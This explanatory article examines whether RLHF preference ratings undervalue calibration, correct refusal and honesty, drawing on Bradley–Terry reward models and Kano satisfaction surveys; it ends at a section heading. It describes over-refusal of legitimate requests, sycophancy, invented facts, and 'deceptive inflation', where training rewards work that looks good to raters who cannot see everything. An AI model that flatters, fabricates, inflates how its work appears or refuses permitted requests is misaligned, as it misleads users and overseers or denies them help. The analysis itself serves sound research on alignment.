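# Do human preference ratings undervalue safety properties that users notice only when they are missing?

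## How preference ratings train AI models, and what "undervalue" could mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text piece by piece after learning to predict the next piece across a vast amount of writing. After this first training, a model can write fluently but isn't yet a usable assistant. In an example from the online RLHF Book by machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, a model at this stage completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with stray facts about governors, senators and the calendar. Developers therefore train the model further, partly on preference ratings, which are people's judgements of how good an answer is. Besides style, these ratings help determine whether the finished assistant admits doubt, refuses dangerous requests and gives users unwelcome news. Whether raters give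 those habits enough weight is disputed, and the answer depends on how ratings are used in training.

### From a choice to a score

The basic unit of preference data is the pairwise comparison, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of the method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test and gave them written instructions. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Other developers show two answers and ask how much better one is, on a five- or eight-point scale. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, developers commonly reduce even these ratings to a win or loss before training. The winning answer only has to be better than the other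 one, so both may be wrong.

The developer then fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is itself a language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives about 0.73, a prediction that raters will pick A 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. To fit the reward model, the training program computes a penalty for each recorded choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the rater picked. In this example, it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The program keeps adjusting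 the reward model to lower the average penalty. Ouyang and colleagues did this with answers to about 33,000 prompts.

The same formula, used in reverse, gives the "weight" of a property a fairly exact meaning. Suppose two answers are identical except that one includes a justified warning of doubt. If raters pick the answer with the warning 73 times in 100, the warning is worth one point of score. If they pick it 52 times in 100, the warning is worth 0.08 points, and if they pick it 45 times in 100, it is worth about −0.2 points.

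The formula is used more for convenience than as a theory of how people judge. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call it common and successful in this use, but point out that it came from matching players in games and that nobody had made clear why it should suit sparse comparisons between answers. Lambert raises another concern in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, which is that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length. A gain in one property can therefore outweigh a loss in another. For example, an answer that loses half a point for an unsupported claim but gains 0.8 for warmth and tidy layout ends up with a higher score.

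The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the strict sense. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats over many prompts, about 31,000 of them in the OpenAI work, and no person reads the answers along the way, since the reward model stands in for the raters. What the algorithm maximises is

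average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the assistant's probabilities for different answers move away from those it began with, and β sets how much that movement costs. Developers include the second term because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in. Push too hard against it and the assistant drifts towards answers that score well without being any good.

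RLHF is now only one part of this later training. The RLHF Book places it between a stage in which the model imitates example answers and one in which it practises on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Developers also use AI models to make some of the comparisons, and Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems is unknown outside the companies. Findings about human raters are therefore still relevant to part of how current assistants are trained, but outsiders can't tell how large that part is.

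### Calibration, correct refusal and honesty

Calibration is how closely the confidence an answer states or implies matches how often such answers are right. Suppose a user asks when the bridge in a small town opened, and the model gets obscure dates like this right six times in ten. "Probably 1931, though I am not sure of the date" is better calibrated than "It opened in 1931," but the difference shows only over many questions. If the bridge did open in 1931, the blunt answer looks better, even though answers like it are wrong four times in ten. Hedging, which means using wording that expresses doubt, is bad calibration when the model is nearly always right about the subject. Ouyang and colleagues list long hedging answers to simple questions among the faults of their own trained model.

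Correct refusal means declining a request that should be declined, and it covers two different situations. In the first, the request is harmful. For example, a user asks how to put software on a partner's phone that secretly forwards the partner's messages. One answer lists the steps, while the other declines and offers to talk about the user's suspicions. In the second, the model doesn't know the answer. For example, a user asks how the town council voted last night, and the model has no means of looking it up. One answer invents a vote of seven to two, while the other admits ignorance. The model could have fulfilled the harmful request, but it could not answer the council question, so saying "I don't know" there is an extreme case of calibration.

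Over-refusal is declining a request that the model should have answered. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and the assistant declines because the question touches on toxic gas, a rater is right to mark it down. Researchers who count all refusals together cannot tell whether raters are penalizing justified refusals or over-refusals. Which refusals are justified is partly a matter of policy. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented a version of the company's public rules for its models that was meant to cover every reason for refusing.

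Honesty is harder to define. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI currently defines it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. If a user asks an assistant to check twelve links in a document and two fail to load, it would be dishonest to answer "I checked all twelve and they work" and honest to answer "I checked ten, and two would not load." Strictly, honesty compares a statement with what the speaker believes. Ouyang and colleagues concede that they could not read a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether statements about the world are true. Researchers can make a similar substitution by counting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

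Sycophancy is a failure of honesty in which an assistant agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, an assistant might tell a user that a business plan is ready for investors when the budget leaves out rent. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic, in violation of OpenAI's own rules.

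These categories overlap. The invented council vote is a hallucination, a missing refusal and a piece of false confidence all at once.

The quality researcher Noriaki Kano classed a property as "must-be" if its absence angers customers but its presence pleases them little or not at all. If calibration, correct refusal and honesty are must-be properties of an assistant, raters may give an answer hardly any credit for having them, and training on the ratings would then do little to produce them.

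### Undervalued by what yardstick?

Raters undervalue a property when they give it less weight than they should, so judging whether they do requires a standard for the right weight. One standard is the weight the same person would give it with full information. For example, a rater who preferred the blunt date for the bridge might choose differently after learning how often such dates are wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for safety research, sets nearly the highest possible version of this standard. It aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the AI's output and could reflect on it without limit. Nobody can observe that judgement, but researchers can approximate it by showing raters a fact-check before they choose, or by asking them again once the consequences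 are known.

Safety properties also affect people other than the user. The partner whose phone is monitored never sees the comparison, and neither does a reader to whom the user forwards an invented statistic. Paid raters are often not users themselves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. By this second standard, the right weight for a safety property is the one that everyone affected would give it.

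The third standard is the developer's written rules, which are the easiest to apply because outsiders can read them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the company's rules around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. But a company's rules and the ratings it collects can differ by design. In the 2022 work, the team prioritised helpfulness during training when it conflicted with harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the team asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, the paper explains, this was what it really cared about. By the standard of those evaluations, the training ratings gave harmlessness too little weight because of the project's design, not the raters' tastes. Preference ratings are therefore not always a pure measure of what people like.

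The standards give different results for the hidden phone software. The user wants the steps and would still want them after learning every relevant fact, so by the standard of the user's own informed wishes, a rating in favour of the compliant answer undervalues nothing. By the standard of the partner's interests, or of a rule against helping people spy on each other, the same rating badly undervalues refusal. Rules can also overvalue refusal. If a rule barred all talk of medicine doses, a model following it would turn away a carer trying to avoid an overdose, and a rater who disliked that refusal would have the stronger case.

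The choice of standard matters much less for calibration, since hardly any user or bystander gains from a wrong date stated confidently. Flattery is an intermediate case, because a person can know that praise is inflated and want it anyway. OpenAI's new rules are meant to manage this tension. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" falls short, and models should consider how the user might respond to relevant information. They should not, however, treat a guess about the user's later view as a decision the user has already made.

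### Not seen, discounted or disliked

If ratings do fall short of one of these standards, the reason could be that raters cannot see the property at all, just as they cannot tell a false date from a true one by looking at it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes RLHF as dependent on people judging helpfulness, factuality and safety accurately, and warns that unreliable feedback can reward answers that only look good. If this explanation is right, raters given the missing fact should shift towards the better answer. Shah and colleagues propose providing such information routinely by having a second copy of the model point out flaws to the human judge, who can then penalise those they would otherwise have missed.

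A rater may also notice the property but give it little weight. Such a rater can correctly identify the answer that contains an invented fact when asked, but still picks it as the better answer overall, perhaps for its clarity. The rating form used by Ouyang and colleagues makes it possible to check for this. It had an overall score from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no boxes for hallucination, harmful advice and other faults, so a rater who ticked "hallucination" and still gave a 6 had noticed the fault and discounted it. In the formula, the property has a small positive weight, like the 0.08 above, and further information barely changes it.

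The third possibility is that raters see the property and dislike it, so its weight is negative. When two answers differ only in a hedge, a refusal or a criticism, and raters know this, they pick the answer without it more than half the time. Giving raters more information won't fix this, and drawing attention to the property may make it worse. Lambert places sycophancy among the biases that come from the raters themselves and often fall outside the criteria a developer would think to write down.

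These distinctions are harder to draw in real experiments. A rater who rejects a refusal may object to its preachy tone rather than to the refusal itself, so researchers need to test several wordings of the same refusal before concluding that raters dislike it. A fact-check gives raters information, but it also hints at which answer the researchers favour. An average weight near zero might mean that all raters are indifferent to a hedge, or that half want one and half strongly dislike it. Even the screened and instructed raters at OpenAI agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

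The explanations also affect which standard we can use to say that a rating undervalues something. A rater who misses a false date that would have bothered them has undervalued accuracy by their own standards. A rater who knows everything relevant and still prefers flattery has not, so calling that rating a mistake requires appealing to other people's interests or to a rule.

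## Satisfaction surveys and properties that people take for granted

Kano's idea of must-be properties comes from research on customer satisfaction. He and three colleagues set it out in 1984 in a Japanese journal of quality control, building on Frederick Herzberg's 1959 work on job satisfaction. Herzberg separated "hygiene factors", such as pay and working conditions, from "motivators", such as achievement and recognition. Bad working conditions make people unhappy, but good ones don't make them enthusiastic. In *Conversational User Interfaces for Online Shops?*, Baier, Rese and Röglinger (2018) match hygiene factors to Kano's must-be properties and motivators to the properties he called attractive. They add that Herzberg had no counterpart for properties that please people more the better they get.

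### Two questions and a table

A Kano survey asks two questions about each property: how would you feel if the product had it, and how would you feel if it did not? Respondents choose from the same five answers each time, from "I like it" to "I dislike it". For an AI assistant, the questions might be "How would you feel if the assistant told you when it was unsure?" and "How would you feel if it did not?" Nayebi and Ruhe (2019), in *Asymmetric Release Planning*, reproduce the table that turns each pair of answers into a category:

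| With the property (down) / without it (across) | Like | Expect | Neutral | Can live with | Dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Like** | Questionable | Attractive | Attractive | Attractive | One-dimensional |
| **Expect** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Neutral** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Can live with** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
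| **Dislike** | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Questionable |

A one-dimensional property, such as a phone's battery life, pleases people when it is there and annoys them when it isn't. An attractive property pleases people when it is there but doesn't bother them when it isn't. People don't care either way about an indifferent property, and they would rather do without a reverse one. Analysts label a pair of answers "questionable" if the answers contradict each other, as when someone likes both the presence and the absence of the property. They usually assign the property to the most common category among respondents.

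In the assistant example, an "indifferent" result would suggest that people care little about warnings of doubt, and a "reverse" result would suggest that they dislike them. But no category covers people who fail to notice the property, because the question draws their attention to it. Someone could sincerely say in a survey that they want warnings of doubt and still never notice when an assistant sounds overconfident.

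The table also shows that a single answer separates people who regard a property as must-be from those who regard it as one-dimensional. Both groups dislike its absence, but they differ in whether they say they "like" its presence or give a cooler reply, usually "I expect it". The wording of that reply is a problem. According to *Prioritization of Quality Principles for Health Apps Using the Kano Model*, "must-be" is a poor translation of Kano's Japanese term, *atarimae*, which is closer to "expected" or "normal". Many English questionnaires offer the answer "It must be that way", which sounds like a demand. The health-app survey, which was in German, used a phrase meaning "I take this for granted". The two wordings could give different results for an AI assistant, since a person can insist that it must be honest without taking for granted that it will be.

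### Measuring satisfaction and dissatisfaction separately

Reporting only the most common category hides everyone who answered differently, so analysts often calculate two coefficients as well. If A, O, M and I are the numbers of people whose answers fall into the attractive, one-dimensional, must-be and indifferent categories, then

better = (A + O) / (A + O + M + I)

worse = −(O + M) / (A + O + M + I)

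"Better" is the share of these people whom the property would please, and "worse" is the share whom its absence would displease, with a minus sign that some authors leave out. Suppose 100 people answer the questions about warnings of doubt, with A = 10, O = 20, M = 55 and I = 15. "Better" is then (10 + 20)/100 = 0.30, and "worse" is −(20 + 55)/100 = −0.75. Many more people would mind losing the warnings than would be pleased to have them, which is the pattern for a must-be property.

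Neither formula counts reverse answers. If another 40 people took the survey and all disliked the warnings, the coefficients would still be 0.30 and −0.75. This is a serious gap for refusals and expressions of doubt, since active dislike is one of the main explanations for their low ratings. Any Kano survey of these properties should report reverse answers separately.

In an invented example from Nayebi and Ruhe, a developer who looks only at satisfaction leaves out a feature that the customer would be very unhappy without. The customer scores nine possible features of a video service from 1 to 9, once for satisfaction if the feature is there and once for dissatisfaction if it isn't. Parental control gets 2 for satisfaction and 9 for dissatisfaction, while instant streaming gets 9 and 1. The developer can build only three features. Choosing the three with the highest satisfaction scores leaves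 out parental control and gives a total satisfaction of 27, but the six missing features cause a total dissatisfaction of 46. Choosing the three that would be missed most, including parental control, cuts dissatisfaction to 25 but gives a total satisfaction of only 6.

### How far to trust the categories

Chapman and Callegaro (2022), two survey researchers at Google, give the most detailed criticism in *Kano Analysis*. They object that respondents must predict their feelings about an imaginary product, and that the five answers overlap, since a person can both like and expect a faster phone. They also surveyed 10,638 people about three features of a future phone: a touch screen, a better camera and wireless charging.

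In one version of the survey, 1,501 people answered the same question about cable-free charging twice, a few seconds apart. Of those who first chose "I like it", 91% chose it again. Of those who first chose "I expect it", only 39% repeated the answer and 41% switched to "I like it". The difference between these two answers separates must-be from one-dimensional properties. Suppose all 55 must-be respondents in the example above had said that they expected warnings of doubt, and 41% of them switched to "I like it". About 22 people would move from must-be to one-dimensional, which would become the most common category. "Better" would rise from 0.30 to about 0.52, while "worse" would stay at −0.75. The results would still show that people resent the absence of warnings, but would be much weaker evidence that they give no credit for their presence.

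This evidence is weaker than the survey's size suggests. The published percentages imply that only 74 people chose "I expect it" the first time, and few people had reason to expect a phone that charges without a cable. Chapman and Callegaro suggest that answers about the touch screen could be similarly unstable, but they didn't test this. People may well be more consistent about features they have used for years.

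The authors also drew 1,000 random samples of various sizes from their data to see how often each feature fell into its usual category. With 12 respondents, all three features did so only 45% of the time. This rose to 65% with 50 respondents and 85% with 200, so they recommend at least 200. Practitioners often use fewer. In *Kano Best Practices*, a set of Microsoft training slides, Pomeroy and Smith report one recommendation of 50 to 300 respondents and another of 15 to 20.

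Nearly all the instability came from the camera, which 31% of answers classed as attractive, 24% as indifferent, 23% as one-dimensional and 16% as must-be. The touch screen, which 60% of answers classed as must-be, was classified correctly in 94% of samples of only ten people. A sample of 200 is therefore a sensible minimum when nobody knows how divided people are, although a small survey can still detect a clear majority. But a larger sample would not show that the categories mean what Kano thought they meant.

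This evidence supports Kano's basic premise more than it supports his questionnaire. Chapman and Callegaro let people tick several answers at once and found that "like" and "dislike" did not behave as opposite ends of one scale. They caution that some people may tick more boxes than others, but they agree with Kano that satisfaction needs more than one dimension. Souders and Yu, researchers in psychology and information systems, also argue that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are distinct and can coexist. They recommend measuring each on its own scale, which would avoid making people choose between "like" and "expect".

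### Inferring the categories from ratings and complaints

Penalty-reward contrast analysis uses ratings of an existing product instead of hypothetical questions. Users rate each property and their overall satisfaction. Researchers then estimate how much, compared with a middling rating, a very low rating of a property lowers overall satisfaction and a very high one raises it. Suppose users who rate an assistant's accuracy as poor are 1.2 points less satisfied overall than those who rate it as average, while those who rate it as excellent are only 0.2 points more satisfied. Accuracy would then have a large penalty and a small reward, much like a must-be property.

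Mikulić and Prebežac (2011), in *A critical review of techniques for classifying quality attributes*, compared five ways of sorting properties into Kano's categories. They consider penalty-reward analysis useful for measuring how properties affect overall satisfaction, but doubt that it can identify Kano's categories. Kano's theory concerns how well a product actually performs, while the analysis uses how well customers think it performs. The difference between actual and perceived performance could be especially large for calibration. If an assistant confidently gives wrong dates and a user never discovers the errors, the user may rate its accuracy as excellent, and the analysis would then treat the assistant as accurate and the user as satisfied.

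The review rejects another technique, the importance grid, which compares how important people say a property is with how strongly it predicts their satisfaction. It describes analyzing complaints and compliments as valid in principle but of doubtful reliability. According to the review, only Kano's questionnaire and direct classification, in which respondents sort properties into the categories themselves, can be used before a product exists.

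### Expectations rise

Even a reliable classification can go out of date. *AI-Enhanced Kano Model for Data-driven Customer Analytics* (Potra, Tărăbîc and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of high-speed internet, which people once found attractive and now regard as a basic need. Pomeroy and Smith likewise describe a Kano survey as a snapshot, because delight fades as novelty wears off. They also mention a study of Microsoft Windows that found major differences between countries.

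Users' reactions to an assistant that admits ignorance might change in the same way. The habit could at first please people who are used to invented answers, then become something they notice only when it is missing. So the must-be label may apply only to future users, or only to experienced ones.

### Kano surveys of chatbots and other AI services

Researchers have applied Kano's method to several AI services, but they have mostly asked what the service should do, not whether people can trust what it tells them. Baier and colleagues surveyed customers of a German online fashion retailer. One group of 2,165 people judged 13 uses of chatbots in messaging apps, and another group of 2,025 judged 13 uses of voice assistants. On average, most uses were classed as indifferent, which Baier and colleagues attribute partly to inexperience. Only 1.3% of the voice-assistant group already used such devices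 to communicate with companies. One question was about getting answers quickly, but none was about whether the answers would be correct.

The Korean paper *A Study on the Satisfaction and Dissatisfaction in AI Chatbot* (Yang [양], 2022) classified 14 factors and found that users regarded interactivity as a must-be factor. Dissatisfied users tended to leave the service rather than complain. If users of today's assistants do the same, the people most bothered by a failure may be missing from the feedback that developers collect.

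Wenninger, Rau and Röglinger (2022) studied properties closer to safety in *Improving customer satisfaction in proactive service design*. They asked 259 people in the UK and the US about a smart fridge that suggests or orders food. Respondents considered the ability to reverse the service's decisions highly important, and it fell between the must-be and one-dimensional categories. They tended to reject a version that decided and bought things entirely by itself, but they cared less about risks to their personal data.

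*Assessing Visitor Expectations of AI Nursing Robots in Hospital Settings* (Kang and Wu, 2024) reports a survey of 457 visitors to a heart hospital in Wuhan about 15 functions of a nursing robot. Four functions were classified as must-be: monitoring illness, keeping patients company, moving patients and goods, and giving advice and education. A function that covered preventing falls and warning of danger was one-dimensional. Monitoring illness was among the top priorities of visitors seeking admission but among the lowest of those attending outpatient examinations.

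These studies are not closely related to honesty, but they are evidence against assuming that people take every safety property for granted. Some respondents gave credit for reversible decisions, and the hospital visitors as a group gave credit for protection from accidents.

Evidence about current assistants comes from complaints. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed chat assistant users and found that hallucination and censorship were the two most common themes among 170 written frustrations. The researchers didn't check whether independent coders would sort the comments the same way, so they present the counts only as a rough guide. The complaints show that people resent invented facts, but they can't show whether people give credit for accuracy, because users also complain when one-dimensional properties, which raise satisfaction when present, are missing. "Censorship" here means refusing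 legitimate requests or sanitising creative work, so these complaints are about over-refusal. They don't show how users would feel if an assistant stopped making correct refusals.

There appears to be no Kano or penalty-reward study, at least in English, that tests calibration or correct refusals in AI assistants, so calling them must-be properties is an untested analogy. A useful survey would ask separately about warnings of doubt, admissions of ignorance and refusals of harmful requests, and would repeat some questions to check whether people can reliably tell "like" from "expect". Questions about harmful requests would also need to specify who is asking, since people might resent being refused themselves but want others to be refused. Even a clear must-be result would describe feelings about an assistant's general behaviour, and the same asymmetry might not appear in pairwise comparisons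 of individual answers.

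## Theory: what a choice between two answers can record

A user normally sees one answer at a time, so an honest answer may get no credit because nothing went wrong. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers side by side. If only one contains an invented fact, a rater who resents invented facts can penalise the failure in full by choosing the other. This is a serious objection to the idea that preference ratings undervalue must-be properties.

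The Bradley–Terry formula makes the objection more precise because it uses only the difference between two scores. Suppose raters take accuracy for granted, so that it adds nothing to an answer's score, while an invented fact lowers the score by 2.94 points. Kano's questionnaire would classify accuracy as a must-be property. If accuracy instead delighted raters and added 2.94 points, while an invented fact left the score unchanged, the questionnaire would classify it as an attractive property. The difference is 2.94 points in both cases, so raters would pick the accurate answer 95% of the time and a developer would train the same assistant. Kano's asymmetry alone is therefore no reason to expect ratings to undervalue must-be properties.

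Psychologists have found that side-by-side comparison can give more weight to properties that people otherwise overlook. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a special language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200), but those who saw only one candidate offered far less if it was the experienced one ($26,800 against $32,700). Few people could tell whether 10 programs was a lot without seeing 70 beside it. Similarly, a warning of doubt might stand out more when the other answer lacks one.

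This explanation assumes that people can see how the options differ, care about the difference and know which direction is better. The number of programs was printed in each candidate's description, but invented facts in an answer aren't labelled. A hedge is easy to see, but a rater who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether it is justified. However, in *Attribute–Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, Nowlis and Simonson (1997) found that comparing consumer brands directly gave more weight to attributes that are easy to compare precisely, such as price, while rating them separately gave more weight to attributes that mean more on their own, such as brand name. Raters can compare the length and layout of two answers at a glance, so choosing between answers could favour those properties over accuracy.

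### A failure in one answer in fifty

Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain an invented fact. If these errors occur independently, the chance that exactly one of two answers contains an invented fact is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%. In 96% of pairs, neither answer does, and those choices carry no information about the failure. In practice, a prompt that leads the model to invent a fact once is likely to do so again, so even fewer pairs would differ.

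The rarity of a failure does not bias the result. If raters always notice the invented fact and then choose the sound answer 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the sound answer a score advantage equal to the log-odds, ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The advantage would be the same whether the failure occurred in 2% of answers or 20%.

Now suppose raters notice the invented fact only 20% of the time and otherwise choose at random. The sound answer wins

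0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.59

of these comparisons, and the log-odds fall to 0.36, about an eighth of the previous value. Stronger feelings about invention would hardly help. Even if raters rejected every invented fact they noticed, the sound answer would win only 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41.

Rarity then makes this weak signal hard to measure. Among 1,000 random comparisons, about 39 would differ on the failure, and the 59% would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. A developer could not tell from those choices whether raters favoured the sound answer at all. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin would shrink to about 5 points. A reward model also improves less by learning the property when raters often miss the failure. If raters always notice, a model that takes invented facts into account has an average penalty about 0.019 lower than one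 that ignores them. If they notice 20% of the time, the difference is about 0.0006.

So far, raters who miss the failure have had no reason to prefer either answer, but an invented detail can make the failing answer sound better informed. If these raters choose the failing answer a share q of the time, the sound answer wins 0.19 + 0.80 × (1 − q) of the comparisons, which falls below half once q exceeds about 61%.

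| How raters behave | Sound answer wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Always notice the failure | 95% | 2.94 |
| Notice 20% of the time, otherwise choose at random | 59% | 0.36 |
| Notice 20% of the time, otherwise choose the failing answer 61.25% of the time | 50% | 0 |
| Notice 20% of the time, otherwise choose the failing answer 70% of the time | 43% | −0.28 |

In the last row, raters appear to prefer answers with invented facts, even though those who noticed an invented fact rejected the answer 95% of the time. Estimates of how much raters dislike a failure are noisy when the failure is rare and too small when raters miss it. They can also have the wrong sign when the failure tends to occur alongside something raters like.

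A reward model could in principle undo the reversal by learning separate weights for detail and invention, but it would need pairs in which both answers sound equally detailed and only one is true. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out the conditions for reading causes from preference data. Every combination of the relevant features has to be possible. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects, and if they usually do, separating them takes a lot of data. Also, no unrecorded trait of the raters may affect both which answers they see and which they choose. The paper gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Such experts are probably better at catching invented facts too, so a detection rate measured on their questions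 might not hold for anyone else. Even a perfect separation of detail from invention would only bring the log-odds back to 0.36, because raters would still miss most of the failures.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The worked example treats a rater who misses the failure as tossing a coin, possibly a biased one. A more careful rater might allow for what they can't see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a rater mathematically. Something happens, such as an assistant installing software, and the rater sees only a trace of it, such as a log file. The rater has a belief about how likely each possible event is, given that trace, and values the trace accordingly:

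perceived value = sum over possible events of (believed probability × true value)

The rater then chooses between two traces according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using these perceived values. If the developer assumes that raters see everything, the reward model learns the perceived values, and training maximises how good the assistant's work looks.

Suppose a user asks when a small town's bridge opened, and a correct date is worth 1 point, a false one −3 and an admission of ignorance 0. A rater who can't check the date, but believes that 80% of such dates are right, values it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2 and prefers it to the admission. If only 60% are right, the true average value is −0.6, but training on the rater's choices would still teach the assistant to give a date every time. Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better to the rater than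 the best possible behaviour would, and the rater overestimates it more on average. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive.

The other failure they predict is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up some real value so that the rater won't underestimate its work. In their example, an assistant installs a software package, and the normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A suspicious rater takes the empty log to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant therefore learns to prove it did the work by producing a long log, which the rater would rather not read. Distrustful raters could similarly push a chatbot to explain correct answers laboriously.

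Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest perceived value. If that behaviour is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best to the rater, the trained assistant must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem does not show how often this happens with real assistants. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't calculate expected values in this way, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

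Under this model, raters could also reward calibration without catching individual errors. For a rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved, the perceived and true values would agree on average. In the bridge example, a rater who knew that only 60% of the dates were right would value a confident date at −0.6 and choose the admission of ignorance. Telling raters how often an assistant is wrong on a type of question might therefore help even when nobody can check the particular answer.

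Developers could instead try to correct for what raters believe. In four small simulations of software installation, standard training never found the best behaviour, while a method given the simulated rater's beliefs found it in three. Knowing the beliefs is not always enough, because if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, the rater's choices show only an average value for the two cases. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach by representing a belief as how strongly the rater thinks each relevant feature is present. Some ambiguity remains, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs precisely. *RLHS* (2025) extends the argument to raters who see everything that has happened so far but can't foresee the consequences, such as a user acting on bad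 advice a week later.

### When the scores don't fit the choices

The Bradley–Terry formula also no longer holds exactly when raters miss some failures. Suppose that, in the worked example, a warm tone is worth one point, and raters compare a warm answer containing an invented fact with a cool, sound answer. They choose the sound answer 87% of the time if they notice the invention and 27% if they miss it. With a 20% detection rate, the sound answer wins 39% of the comparisons. But the separately estimated weights, 0.36 for soundness and −1 for the cooler tone, add up to a prediction of 35%, so no set of scores can match the win rates for every pair.

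Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, without assuming that the formula is true, that the training program in such cases finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pairs that compare a rare failure with a sound answer therefore have little influence on the scores. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the formula held and by 6.6 points when it didn't. More data would not remove the part of the error that comes from using the wrong formula.

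The formula holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate pools. Pukdee and colleagues consider it a warning sign if the winning answer is an edited version of the losing one. This could affect safety data, since correcting one false sentence is an obvious way to make a pair that differs only in accuracy.

They also trained simple reward models on four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. The models trained on two datasets with many safety comparisons were right 74% and 75% of the time, against 82% for the model whose training data matched the test. They attribute part of the gap to training comparisons that poorly covered the kinds of difference in the test. They didn't try training on general comparisons and testing on safety, which matters more for whether ratings undervalue safety.

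Kano's asymmetry can still cause errors if a model assumes that every one-point improvement is worth the same amount. Suppose raters score answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. They are equally happy with a 3, 4 or 5, but a 2 lowers their overall opinion by three points. If 2% of answers score 2, 18% score 3, 40% score 4 and 40% score 5, the best-fitting straight line rises by only 0.21 points per step. It therefore predicts that falling from 3 to 2 lowers raters' opinion by 0.21 points instead of 3, and that rising from 3 to 5 raises it by 0.42 points when it actually makes no difference. Fitting the line to differences between random pairs of answers gives the same slope.

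Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study this problem in data where people score several criteria and then give an overall rating. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. They prove that for some preferences of this kind, a linear model remains badly wrong no matter how much data it has. The same is true of common extensions that transform each criterion's scale nonlinearly or let criteria interact. These are worst cases, and the proof assumes that every combination of scores is equally common.

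Their analysis of about 332,000 Tripadvisor hotel ratings found a pattern much like the one in the accuracy example. With the other criteria held at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference to the overall rating, while raising it from four to five made almost none. Among peer reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, by contrast, a one-point improvement on one criterion raised the overall rating more when the paper was otherwise strong (about 1.2 points) than when it was otherwise weak (about 0.4). So the penalty for one bad feature is not always the dominant effect.

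Kitch and Shah also prove that unbalanced data can reverse the apparent importance of two criteria. Suppose raters give an answer 1 point if it is both honest and clear and 0 otherwise, so that the two properties matter equally. If 98% of answers are honest and 80% are clear, independently of each other, a linear model with no constant term gives honesty a weight of 0.07 and clarity 0.91. Honesty's weight is so low because many honest answers are unclear and score zero. Adding a constant term changes the weights to 0.80 and 0.98. Constants cancel out in pairwise comparisons, so this milder distortion is the better guide to preference training.

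A reward model is usually a large neural network and can learn thresholds if its training data includes enough examples on both sides of them. The risk of missing a threshold is greater for researchers who summarise preference data with one weight per property, and for developers who add up scores on separate criteria.

### One score for raters who want different things

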